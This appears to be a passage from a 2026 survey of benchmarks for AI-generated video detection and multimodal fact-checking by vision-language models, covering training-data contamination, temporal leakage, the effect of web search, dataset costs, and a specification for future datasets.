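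### Results on current video generators

Video generators have improved greatly since 2024. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan et al., 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them made or altered with recent generators such as Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes. If 1% of the videos on a platform were fake, even the best detector at that threshold would flag about seven real videos for every fake one.

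Two separate causes lowered the detectors' scores. New generators and subjects reduced the AUC of one detector, Skyra-RL, from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression. Compression destroyed the faint traces that other detectors rely on. WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5 after five rounds of compression, as happens when people repost videos from app to app. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a similar result from another benchmark, in which simple changes in quality defeated most free detectors.

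These videos are synthetic samples, and the compression is simulated. Liu and colleagues compressed 60% of them at least five times, without evidence that videos are usually reposted that often. The results are probably too pessimistic for fresh uploads. But people did no better. On 22 of the clips, 225 volunteers were right 54.7% of the time, barely above the 54.5% they would have scored by always answering "fake".

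How someone made a fake also affects how easy it is to detect. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that most detectors did worst on altered versions of real videos, better on videos generated from a picture, and best on videos generated from text alone. It also reports that vision-language models were unreliable for this task.

Other 2026 benchmarks cover particular risks. *DF26* (2026) has 2,420 generated and 271 real videos of people speaking in public, including output from commercial systems such as Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. A detector that always answered "fake" would be 89.9% accurate on this set. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) pairs real crisis footage with generated versions, so a detector can't rely on the subject to tell them apart. Commercial generators refused some of the requests, and the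 missing videos are probably among the more sensitive ones. Propagandists could still make such videos with an unrestricted model.

### Humour, art or misinformation

Even a perfect deepfake detector would flag a lot of harmless material. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* introduces S-HArM, a dataset of 9,576 posts with AI-generated images, divided equally among those three categories. An existing detector flagged 82% of the images as AI-generated, but that doesn't help identify which posts are misinformation.

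The researchers inferred the labels from where items were posted and from Community Notes. Art came from communities devoted to AI art on Reddit and X, and most of the humour came from joke and meme subreddits. Misinformation came from X posts whose Community Notes mentioned AI and marked the post as misleading but not satirical. None of the misinformation came from Reddit, so a model can partly predict the label from the platform alone. A program that labelled every X post "misinformation" and every Reddit post "humour" would be right 62.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

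To get enough training data, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to make new versions of ordinary images from Reddit and X, which they combined with the original text. Their best network scored 96.6% on held-out samples made this way but only 71.6% on the real posts. A similar network given only the text scored 65.4%.

The network recognised 85.6% of the misinformation on X but only 13.6% of the humour there, compared with 69.6% of the humour on Reddit. The researchers point out that X supplied few of the humorous training examples. The network may have learned to recognise the style of joke subreddits rather than humour itself. A platform that used it to choose posts for review would risk wrongly flagging satire on X.

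These labels also only approximate intent. The writer of a Community Note can show that a post is misleading but can't know whether the poster meant to deceive anyone. Intent can change as an image spreads. If someone generates an image as a joke and a stranger reposts it believing it is real, the two posts need different labels.

### Why "AI-generated" and "misleading" need separate labels

Whether media are AI-generated depends on how someone made them. Whether a post is misleading depends on what it leads people to believe. All four combinations occur:

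| | Misleading | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | A generated picture of an "ancient stone in Antarctica", posted as evidence of a cover-up | A generated picture in a community for AI art |
| Not AI-generated | The Hangzhou police drill, posted as a real emergency | A news clip with an accurate title |

If a dataset uses one label for both AI-generated and misleading videos, a detector trained on it learns to flag harmless AI-generated art and to miss real footage of a police drill that is presented misleadingly. The second mistake would be very common, since most of the misinformation in fact-checkers' records doesn't involve AI-generated media.

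Merged labels also make some scores impossible to interpret. Deepfake-Eval-2024 labels a politician's speech as real if it has only been dubbed with a translation, and as fake if software has also matched the lips to the new words. That is correct for a test of AI manipulation. But if the translation is accurate, neither version misrepresents what the politician said, and a fact-checker who relied on the "fake" label would wrongly judge the lip-synced version to be misleading.

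## How current models do on recent real claims

Vision-language models are trained on web text that includes fact-checks. A model from 2025 may have been trained on O'Rourke's article about the misspelled "Palestine", and could then label the Columbia post false without examining the photo or searching for evidence. A benchmark would count that answer as correct, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model handles a new rumour.

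Researchers usually look for this problem by comparing a model's performance on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

### Errors before and after the cutoff

Rothermel and colleagues ran this comparison on 2,500 VERITAS claims, 100 from each of the 25 quarters between January 2020 and March 2026. Eight models rated the claims without web search. Lower scores are better on their error measure, and a program that always answers "not enough information" scores about 1. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before the cutoff to above 0.8 on later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7.

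The paper's tables give lower averages than 0.6 and 0.8, which may describe only the periods close to the cutoffs. In the tables, the eight models average 0.49 over all 25 quarters and 0.72 on a larger set of claims from the first quarter of 2026, so the second average is still higher than the first.

Recent claims could also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. More of them involve video, but video and AI-generated media are unlikely explanations because the researchers found the same rise among claims without any media. A change in the topics or wording of the claims is still possible. The researchers also switched to newer language models when they built the latest quarter, which could have altered the claims slightly.

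Rothermel and colleagues report that each model's error rose after its own knowledge cutoff, which is October 2023 for GPT-4o and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. If claims had suddenly become harder, every model's error would have risen at the same time. A gradual increase in difficulty could still produce the reported pattern.

Comparing two models on the same claims would be a stronger test. Suppose an older model's error rises from 0.5 on claims from 2023 to 0.8 on claims from 2024, while a newer model that has read about both years goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The newer model's increase of 0.1 is an estimate of how much harder the claims became. The remaining 0.2 of the older model's increase would then be due to its missing knowledge. (These figures are invented.)

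Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's F1 fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on the newest ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 72.9% to 64.4%. It divided the claims by the same dates for every model instead of using each model's own cutoff. GPT-4o also answered "unknown" for 29% of the newest claims, up from 7.5%, so some of its decline may reflect caution. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study that found no abrupt drop after the cutoff and another that found a decline only for claims labelled real.

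### New claims that a model can answer from memory

A recent claim can be about an old event. In December 2025, people shared a story about an English town that had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. That happened in Scarborough in 2022, and the BBC covered it at the time, so a model could confirm the story from its training data.

He and colleagues tried to measure how common such claims are. They collected 901 English claims published between October and December 2025, after the cutoffs of the four models whose cutoffs are known. They asked each of six models to write a fact-check of every claim from memory. GPT-4o mini then extracted the pieces of evidence from the model's article and from the real fact-check, and software paired them up to give the highest total similarity:

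score = total similarity of the best pairs / number of pieces of evidence in the real fact-check

If the real article has three pieces of evidence and their best matches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the claim's score is 1.8/3 = 0.6, which was the threshold for two of the three similarity measures. The researchers flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold for each of the three measures. The share of flagged claims ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen 3.5.

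"Contaminated" is a harsh word for some of these claims. One flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. The fact-checker pointed out that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. A model that combines those two facts is reasoning as the fact-checker did, even if being too young to serve doesn't strictly prove that he made no such announcement.

He and colleagues then let the models search the web through DEFAME, a fact-checking system that plans a series of searches. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 61.2% on the claims flagged for it and 49.9% on the others, the largest gap among the six models. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were not statistically significant. The researchers analysed the searches of two models and found that both also tried fewer new lines of inquiry on flagged claims. They conclude that memory gives models a shortcut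 to the evidence. However, well-documented facts such as the walrus story are also easier to find, so the flagged claims might be easier even for a model that did not remember them.

Only 154 claims stayed below the threshold on every measure for all six models. DeepSeek had the best macro-F1 on these claims, at 55.9%. Because there are three possible verdicts, this is further above guessing than the same score would be on a two-way test. But 105 of the 154 claims are false, so always answering "refuted" would give an accuracy of 68.2%, higher than any of the six models, although the macro-F1 would be only 27.0%.

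### How much search helps on VERITAS

A model needs to search to check claims it can't remember. Rothermel and colleagues tested the eight models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's knowledge cutoff. Each model rated the claims once from memory and once with up to five web searches per claim. Accuracy in this table is the share of claims the model put in the correct part of the scale (negative, uncertain or positive).

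| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
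| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

Search greatly reduced the error of six models. It had little effect on Llama's error and slightly increased GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o's accuracy rose. No model's error was as low as 0.1, the level Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable for automated fact-checking.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, but Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate. Without search, Opus was far less accurate than Gemini but still had the lower error, evidently because its ratings were more cautious.

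Claims with video were the hardest for almost every model. With search, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.332 on video claims and 0.158 on text-only ones. The difference was small for Opus, at 0.210 and 0.196. The Gemini models processed whole videos, while the others received only five still frames and a transcript. But Opus had a lower error on video than either Gemini model, so seeing the whole video did not determine which model did best.

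Many of the models were also biased toward calling claims false. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.049 on false or misleading claims but 1.210 on acceptable ones. Search narrowed the gap, with errors of 0.132 and 0.643. Opus's errors with search were nearly equal (0.202 and 0.161), while Gemma 4 had a slight bias in the opposite direction. The bias toward "false" may come from the training data, since fact-checkers write mostly about false claims. Most of the acceptable claims in VERITAS are corrected versions of false ones, but this probably doesn't explain the bias, because in a separate check GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had no noticeably larger error on the corrected claims than on claims that were acceptable to begin with.

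Two specialised fact-checking systems did worse than the models they used. With Opus, DEFAME had an error of 0.282 and Loki had an error of 1.638, compared with 0.183 for Opus with a simple search tool. Loki did worse than always answering "not enough information". Its error on acceptable claims was 3.195 out of a maximum of 4, so it must have labelled nearly all of them false.

These scores come from single runs, and at least one is odd. With search, Opus did worse on the 2,500 claims from all 25 quarters (0.305) than on the newest ones (0.183). All the other models did better on the longer period, as expected if memory helps.

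### Why GPT-4o missed more fakes after searching

Xiao and colleagues compared several kinds of search on 240 of the 2,400 posts in XFACTA. The posts date from January 2024 to April 2025, after GPT-4o's cutoff. Their percentages translate into these counts for GPT-4o:

| Evidence | Real posts correct (of 120) | Fake posts correct (of 120) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 109 | 70.8% |
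| Web text found by searching with the post's words | 117 | 92 | 87.1% |
| Web text found by searching with the image | 84 | 103 | 77.9% |
| Both, analysed separately and then combined | 110 | 109 | 91.3% |

Searching with the text of the post helped GPT-4o recognise almost all the real posts, but the model caught 17 fewer fakes than without the search. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-context images. For example, if a post reports a real flood in York with a photo of Calgary, a search for the text confirms the flood but returns nothing about the photo, so the model becomes more confident in the post and accepts it.

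This explanation covers only about half of the change. By the researchers' labels, the net loss was eight out-of-context images, six misleading texts and three deepfakes. Much of the rest probably arose because GPT-4o tended to answer "fake" when it had no evidence, and so caught some fakes without good reason. When search results supported part of a post, it no longer rejected the post by default.

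A reverse image search fills the gap because it finds pages that contain the photo. In the last row of the table, GPT-4o analysed the two kinds of evidence separately, with results from untrustworthy sites removed, and caught as many fakes as it had without evidence. It did almost as well on the 2,160 posts held out for the final test, with 88.6% accuracy.

The web-search test by Yang and colleagues could not have detected this trade-off. To save money, they let each model search only on claims it had already got wrong, so search could correct mistakes but could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They reported that GPT-4o's F1 rose from 64.5% to 83.8% with search.

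XFACTA also tests detectors trained on synthetic samples. SNIFFER scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings but only 56.1% accuracy on XFACTA. HAMMER, trained on the edited faces and captions of DGM4, scored 57.2%. One would expect such low scores if the detectors had learned how researchers make false pairs.

Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on samples from older datasets without giving it evidence. It scored 80.1% on VERITE, 80.7% on NewsCLIPpings and 91.9% on a collection from Snopes and Reuters, compared with 70.5% on XFACTA. They attribute the higher scores to memorisation. This explanation is plausible for famous Snopes rumours but less convincing for NewsCLIPpings, where a simple classifier also scored 80.7% by measuring only how well the photo fits the caption.

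### Near chance on X-POSE

Models did much worse on X-POSE, where guessing scores about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested nine vision-language models for their June 2026 paper. Macro-F1 ranged from 54.5% for Gemma 3 to 61.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57.2% and GPT-5.4 Mini at 57.5%.

The models could not run their own searches in this test. Software had already collected articles for each post, and MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small older model, had picked out the relevant passages. If MiniCPM-V missed the decisive sentence, a stronger model could not search for it. Several of the nine models tested were also the cheaper versions in their families, such as the two GPT "Mini" models. The scores therefore probably underestimate how well the best models would have done if they could run their own searches.

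When the researchers removed the half of the articles that were more recent than the posts, the nine models lost an average of only 1.3 points:

| Model | All evidence | Earlier evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 57.7% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The change may be small because the later articles rarely contained the answer. The researchers had already excluded the main social media platforms, partly to keep out the Community Notes themselves. Another possible explanation is that the models had learned about the events in training, which removing articles from the evidence wouldn't undo.

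To reduce the second problem, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested the models on 571 posts from January to April 2025, again using only earlier evidence. The models scored between 52.8% and 58.7%. The researchers argue that these posts overlap very little with the models' training data, but this is doubtful for the newest models. GPT-5.2's training cutoff is August 2025, so GPT-5.4 Mini's training data may well cover the same events.

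### Results of the AVerImaTeC competition

The AVerImaTeC competition required evidence as well as a verdict. Cao and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Six teams entered the final test, which had 352 claims made between July 2023 and March 2025.

| Team | Main model | Claims credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 192 | 54.5% |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 189 | 53.7% |
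| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 122 | 34.7% |
| XxP | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90 | 25.6% |
| REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83 | 23.6% |
| fv | Not described | 56 | 15.9% |
| Organisers' baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 11.4% |

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the ranking. HUMANE won with an older model than ADA-AGGR's, and AIC CTU, using GPT-5.1, finished almost 20 points behind both. The top two teams also found more of the annotators' evidence, and HUMANE had collected the stored web pages again with better software.

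Cao and colleagues draw three practical lessons. Teams need better software for extracting text from web pages. They should use more than one reverse image search engine, because a single engine may find nothing. The best systems still depend on proprietary models, although ADA-AGGR got better results from open models by training them further. It is less clear whether a system should break a claim into questions and answer them one by one, because ADA-AGGR removed its question-answering step and saved a lot of time with little loss in performance.

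Every team did poorly on claims without enough evidence for a verdict. The baseline scored highest on these claims, at 19%, and HUMANE scored zero.

One weakness of the competition is its automatic scoring of evidence. When people rated how well the systems' evidence covered the annotators' evidence, their ratings correlated at 0.50 with each other but only 0.31 with the automatic scores. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation was 0.06. Cao and colleagues report that human ratings still ranked the teams in a broadly similar order. The large gaps between teams are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and the three-claim gap between first and second place means very little.

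Most teams did better on claims from after January 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the memory problem. HUMANE got credit for 16 of these 22 claims (72.7%), compared with 53.3% of the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. With so few claims, chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Keeping later evidence out

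Search creates a version of the memory problem called temporal leakage. A model tested in 2026 on a post from 2024 may simply find the fact-check that settled the matter. The four main studies guard against this to different degrees.

| Dataset | Evidence from after the claim | Claims that models may remember |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Date filter removes it | The newest quarter is after every model's cutoff |
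| XFACTA | No date filter described; excludes the sites used to build the dataset | All posts are after GPT-4o's cutoff |
| X-POSE | Allowed in the main test, removed in another | A further test uses only posts from early 2025 |
| AVerImaTeC | Supplied pages are from before the claim, with no fact-checking sites | 330 of the 352 test claims are from before Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff |

XFACTA has the weakest protection against leakage. It excludes the sites that supplied its posts and labels, but a search can still find another outlet's article about the same hoax. Some of GPT-4o's improvement with search could therefore come from articles that already give the answer.

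Date filters have faults too. A news site may add a correction to an old article but keep the original date, so the correction gets through. A filter can also remove harmless evidence. For example, the University of Ottawa's address list would help identify Tabaret Hall, but a filter might exclude it if the university had revised the page since 2024.

Even a perfect filter applies only to the search results. A model that was trained on a fact-check can use that information to choose search terms that lead to older pages supporting the answer. The only protection against this is to restrict the test to claims from after the model's training cutoff, and the walrus story shows that this protection is incomplete.

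### Why the same model gets such different scores

Three of these studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. With search, its accuracy was 90.5% on the newest VERITAS claims. Its accuracy was 63.6% on the 154 claims that He and colleagues considered free of contamination, and its macro-F1 on X-POSE was 61.3%. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from the claims, the evidence and the scoring.

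The first two tests are the easiest to compare because both evaluate DEFAME with Gemini 3 Flash on claims that fact-checkers published in ClaimReview, from neighbouring quarters. DEFAME was 87.2% accurate on VERITAS but only about 68% on the full set of 901 claims, so removing contaminated claims explains little of the gap. The gap more likely comes from claims that nobody could resolve. These make up 30 of the 154 claims in the controlled set but almost none in VERITAS, whose filters remove some doubtful cases. A score near 90% therefore applies mainly to clearly worded claims with a clear answer.

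XFACTA and X-POSE differ most in their true posts. XFACTA's come from CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC. Other outlets usually report the same events, so a search can quickly confirm them. X-POSE's true posts are those an X user thought worth a Community Note, and many have no matching news report. A model can do well on XFACTA by separating reported news from rumour, but on X-POSE it must separate true from false among posts that someone already doubted, which is closer to what a platform's review team does. Errors in X-POSE's labels lower scores further.

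Synthetic samples can also make a model look more capable than it is. *MM-VeriAgent* (September 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 78.4% on MMFakeBench without search or other tools, but only 56.7% on X-POSE, even with news articles provided. Much of MMFakeBench consists of mismatched photos or invented scenes, which a model can often reject by noticing that something looks wrong, while a genuine photo with a plausible false caption has no such visual clue.

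These scores describe models from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released newer ones. Even the papers from the second half of 2026 tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing a newer model on the same claims wouldn't be fair, because its training data may include the fact-checks from early 2026. It would need to be tested on claims from after its training cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues have promised to add new claims to VERITAS every quarter until the end of 2028, but the scores in their paper stop at the first quarter of 2026.

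## What a benchmark built from real, recent claims needs

VERITAS is the most developed attempt so far to keep a benchmark supplied with new claims. Rothermel and colleagues wrote software that turns published fact-checks into test claims in seven stages, and used human annotators only to check the results. These are the approximate figures for the April 2026 version:

| Stage | What the software does | Items left | Items rejected |
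|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | Collects ClaimReview records from January 2016 to March 2026 | 398,000 | – |
| 2. Publisher | Keeps records from recognised fact-checkers | 335,000 | 64,000 |
| 3. Article | Downloads the fact-check and strips out adverts and menus | 208,000 | 16,000 |
| 4. Original post | Finds and downloads the post that the article is about | 94,000 | 105,000 |
| 5. Claim | Rewrites the claim and selects its images and videos | 72,000 | 480 |
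| 6. Verdict | Has four language models rate the claim from the article | 36,000 | 318 |
| 7. Correction | Rewrites false claims as true ones | 17,000 corrected claims | At least 10,600 corrections |

The totals in the third column fall by more than the number of rejections because the researchers stopped processing reviews at several stages once they had enough claims. Between stages 5 and 6 the total halves, but the software rejected only 318 claims, all because the four models' outputs differed too much. Over the first six stages, it rejected about 186,000 of the 398,000 reviews, and about 175,000 others never went through every stage.

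Multiplying the pass rates of stages 2, 3 and 4 and the last two together gives a fairer estimate of the yield:

0.84 × 0.92 × 0.47 × 0.98 = 0.36

If the software processed every review, about 36 in 100 would therefore produce a rated claim. Dividing 36,000 by 398,000 would give an estimate of only nine in 100.

Most of the real losses come from stage 4. ClaimReview has a field for the address of the original post, but fact-checkers had filled it in for only 13.3% of the reviews. For the rest, a language model looked for a link in the article, and the software used an archived copy if the original was gone. Persuading fact-checkers to fill in that field would be the best way for a benchmark builder to get more claims from the same fact-checks.

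The reviews came from 848 publishers. In Stage 2, the software kept only reviews from publishers that belong to the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart. Both networks set standards for their members, so Rothermel and colleagues didn't have to judge hundreds of websites themselves.

### What it costs

Rothermel and colleagues spent about $16,500 on the benchmark, or $660 for each of its 25 quarters. Each quarter has 1,000 claims, so each claim cost about 66 cents. They also ran one of the four rating models, Llama 4 Maverick, on their own hardware, which took about 116 GPU hours per quarter.

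These sums exclude the researchers' own time, including time spent repairing the download software when websites change. They also exclude the largest cost, the fact-checkers' investigations, which other organisations have already paid for. A team that had to check 1,000 claims from scratch every quarter would need a much larger budget.

The low price depends on commercial language models, which companies can change or withdraw. To see how much the choice of model matters, the researchers recreated 689 claims from late 2025, mostly using Google's models instead of OpenAI's. The new versions made the same core assertions, and their overall ratings differed from the old ones by a mean squared error of only 0.007. But the same four models did the rating both times, so this experiment tested only the wording of the claims.

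### Why true claims are so scarce

Fact-checkers write mainly about falsehoods, so only about 0.3% of the reviews yield a true claim. Each quarter of VERITAS needs 500 true claims. Finding that many would take about 167,000 reviews a quarter, more than 40% of everything the software collected from ten years of fact-checking.

Other datasets built from fact-checks have the same problem. AVerImaTeC has only 17 true claims outside its hidden test set, and Papadopoulos and colleagues count 292 in M4FC. These numbers limit how well a benchmark can measure false alarms. If a detector is right about a share *p* of *n* true claims, the standard error of that share is

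√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a detector that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9.7 percentage points with 17 true claims, 2.3 points with 292 and 1.8 points with 500. With 17, a good detector and a mediocre one could easily get the same score.

Dataset builders have tried three other sources of true items:

| Source | Dataset | True items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
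| Posts by news outlets | XFACTA | 1,200 | Journalists write differently from most users |
| Posts that a Community Note's writer judged correct | X-POSE | 2,881 | Each label depends on one volunteer |
| False claims corrected by a language model | VERITAS | About 12,300 | Nobody ever posted them |

Xiao and colleagues chose XFACTA's real posts to resemble its fake ones. They collected about five times as many real posts as they needed and kept equal numbers of real and fake posts on each topic. They then turned every image into a list of numbers describing its content and used optimal transport to pick the real posts whose images were, as a group, closest to those in the fake posts. This makes it hard for a detector to succeed by recognising war photos or celebrity portraits.

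The matching doesn't cover writing style, so a detector might still recognise the four newsrooms that supplied the real posts. The labels are also imperfect. Some outlets illustrated a true story with a photo of an unrelated event, and GPT-4o flagged several of these posts as fake. Xiao and colleagues label them real because the outlets didn't intend to mislead, but they also call the model's strictness beneficial. A benchmark that rates context separately could record the mismatched photo without calling the story false.

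The true posts in X-POSE avoid the newsroom style, because many of them come from ordinary users, but their labels are noisier.

### Whether corrected claims bring synthetic samples back

To correct a claim, a language model rewrites the text to agree with the fact-check and leaves the image or video unchanged. For example, the Columbia post might become "This photo shows a misspelled pro-Palestinian slogan on steps at the University of Ottawa". The corrected version then replaces the false one in the dataset.

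A model wrote about half the claims in VERITAS, a benchmark meant to be realistic, and nobody shared them. They aren't synthetic samples in the strict sense, because they are true. Still, Rothermel and colleagues seem generous to VERITAS in their comparison of datasets. They credit it with consisting entirely of real claims or close derivations of them, but give only partial credit to VERITE, in which researchers matched real captions with the wrong photos.

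The researchers' defence is that the corrections rest on real fact-checks and evidence, and that nobody designed them to mislead. The software also excluded 23.1% of the corrections because they were too specific, irrelevant or otherwise not worth sharing, and 9.9% because the rating models disagreed. The researchers cite the low rate of problems that human evaluators reported (5.1%) as well.

This answers the ethical objection to synthetic samples well, since a leaked collection of true statements can't do much harm. It is also good evidence that most of the corrections are accurate, but weaker evidence that they are realistic, because the 5.1% covers original and corrected claims together, and a clear, accurate sentence may not resemble anything people post.

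The main practical risk is that a model can use wording as a shortcut for telling true claims from false ones. The shortcut is easy to see in an optional version of M4FC, for which GPT-4o wrote true captions for some of the images. The generated captions average 109 characters, compared with 77 for real claims, and contain more names. Geng and colleagues therefore advise against training on that version. They still consider it suitable for testing, because two models' scores changed by no more than three points when the generated captions were included.

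Rothermel and colleagues ran a similar check on VERITAS:

| Claims | GPT-5.2's accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 147 original true claims | 71.4% | 88.4% |
| 300 corrected claims | 66.3% | 83.7% |
| 300 original false claims | 82.0% | 74.7% |

Both models did slightly worse on the corrected claims than on the original true ones, although GPT-5.2's mean squared error improved from 0.577 to 0.460. The models therefore don't seem to have exploited the wording, but neither had been trained on VERITAS, and models usually have to learn such shortcuts from examples. The researchers acknowledge that a model fine-tuned on the data might find one.

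A more revealing test would be to train a small text-only classifier to tell the corrected claims from the 147 original true ones. All of these claims are true, so the classifier could succeed only by using differences in style or subject. Training it to separate true claims from false ones would be less informative, because a text-only model can fairly reject some false claims as implausible.

Until someone runs such a test, the safest course is to use several sources of true items and report a separate score for each. A detector that relies on newsroom style would do well on news posts but badly on the true posts from X-POSE. One that recognises a language model's phrasing would do well only on the corrections. If a detector does about equally well on all three, its scores are less likely to come from a shortcut.

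### A specification

The faults of existing datasets suggest nine requirements for a new one. Each has a price:

| Requirement | Reason | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and videos, with dates | Copies in fact-checks often have labels or crosses drawn on them | More than half of the fact-checks may have to go |
| Evidence from before the post | Later articles may give away the verdict | A large stored collection of web pages |
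| Separate labels for authenticity, context, truth and completeness | A single verdict hides which part the detector got wrong | More annotation, and more disagreement |
| Several languages | Results in English may not hold elsewhere | Annotators for each language, and small samples in most |
| Video | Most media-based claims now involve it | Large files and limits on length |
| True claims from several sources | Without them, nobody can measure false alarms | Each source has its own bias |
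| Shortcut tests before release | A high score may have nothing to do with checking | A few small models to train, and possibly data to discard |
| New claims every quarter | Models remember old ones | About $660 plus computing, and scores that soon go out of date |
| Stored copies | Posts and web pages disappear | Copyright and privacy problems |

VERITAS already meets several of these requirements, including video, separate labels and regular renewal. However, it has no annotated evidence and scores only the verdict, so a detector that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason still gets full marks.

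#### Dates and stored evidence

A date limit works only if the dates are correct. Rothermel and colleagues found about 1,200 reviews in which the claim was wrongly dated later than its fact-check. Builders also have to say which date sets the limit. In M4FC, Geng and colleagues describe the limit as the claim's date in one part of the paper and the fact-check's date in another. For the Columbia post, a limit set at the date of Check Your Fact's article, three days after the post, would let through any news story from those three days that repeated PolitiFact's finding.

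Storing evidence in advance gives every team the same material, but the collection has to be large. For the 352 test claims in AVerImaTeC, Cao and colleagues collected 786,022 web addresses through text searches, or about 2,200 per claim. They could extract text from only 64% of those addresses, but that still produced about 7.5 million words per claim, including decoys.

Strict limits also leave some claims with no evidence. After Geng and colleagues removed fact-checks and later pages from the reverse image search results, only 48.6% of the images in M4FC had at least one page left. A benchmark with such limits needs a "not enough evidence" answer, and it should record whether the evidence available at the time was sufficient. Otherwise a detector will lose marks for declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

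#### Languages and sample size

In VERITAS, 39.0% of the claims are in English, 10.9% in Spanish and 5.8% in Hindi. A typical quarter of 1,000 claims therefore has about 390 in English and 58 in Hindi. If a detector classifies 90% of those Hindi claims correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about four points. Only 37 of the 54 languages have at least 50 claims across all 25 quarters, or an average of at least two per quarter.

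Researchers could combine several quarters to get larger samples, but the older claims may be in the models' training data. Keeping the claims recent therefore makes it harder to cover smaller languages. Processing more reviews in those languages each quarter would help, if fact-checkers publish enough of them.

Translations can make the sample look more varied than it is. AFP sometimes publishes the same fact-check in several languages, and Rothermel and colleagues didn't search rigorously for duplicates across languages. They did compare the wording of all 25,000 claims and found that at most 0.45% largely repeated another claim, though this method may miss some translations.

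#### Tests before release

Simple averages reveal some shortcuts. In Factify 2, Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues found that refuted claims average 109 characters, while each of the other four categories averages between 186 and 194. The refuted claims also contain almost no web links. A quick check before the dataset's release would have found both differences.

Other shortcuts show up only when someone trains a model to look for them. Before each release, the builders should train one small classifier on the text alone, one on the images alone and one on incidental details such as length, language and platform. They should publish those scores next to those of full detectors. These classifiers can score above chance, but if the text-only one comes close to the best detector, the benchmark isn't testing much beyond the text.

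These tests need repeating when the data change. Rothermel and colleagues switched to newer Google models when they added data from the first quarter of 2026, and a different model may write in a different style.

#### Renewal and comparable scores

Scores on a benchmark with new claims every quarter aren't directly comparable from one quarter to the next, because the new claims may be harder. One solution is to run a few older models again on each new set, without web search. Their training data can't contain the new claims, so a change in their scores mostly reflects a change in difficulty. This works only as long as companies keep the old models available.

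Small differences between models' scores are also weak evidence that one model is better. Rothermel and colleagues consider only the newest quarter generally suitable for reliable benchmarking, and it has 1,000 claims. If two models are each about 90% accurate, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different way to renew XFACTA. Their detector labels new posts and explains its reasoning, and human reviewers decide whether to add them. In a trial with 500 posts from June and July 2025, the detector labelled 265 as fake and 235 as real. Reviewing posts this way is quicker than doing so unaided, but reviewers who see the detector's answer first may be too ready to accept it, and the benchmark would then favour similar detectors. The method also depends on people continuing to do the work. According to Rothermel and colleagues, XFACTA had not changed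 for more than eight months.

### How this compares with the survey's checklist

In their 2026 survey, Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues give dataset builders a checklist with seven points:

- Choose realistic claims and remove trivial, duplicated or unclear ones.
- Collect evidence that makes checking possible without stating the verdict.
- Document how the labels were assigned, preferably by experts or fact-checkers.
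- Look for imbalances in labels, topics and text.
- Make sure that images are present and relate to the claims.
- Check that superficial clues don't reveal the label.
- Release the data in a stable form, or explain how to rebuild it.

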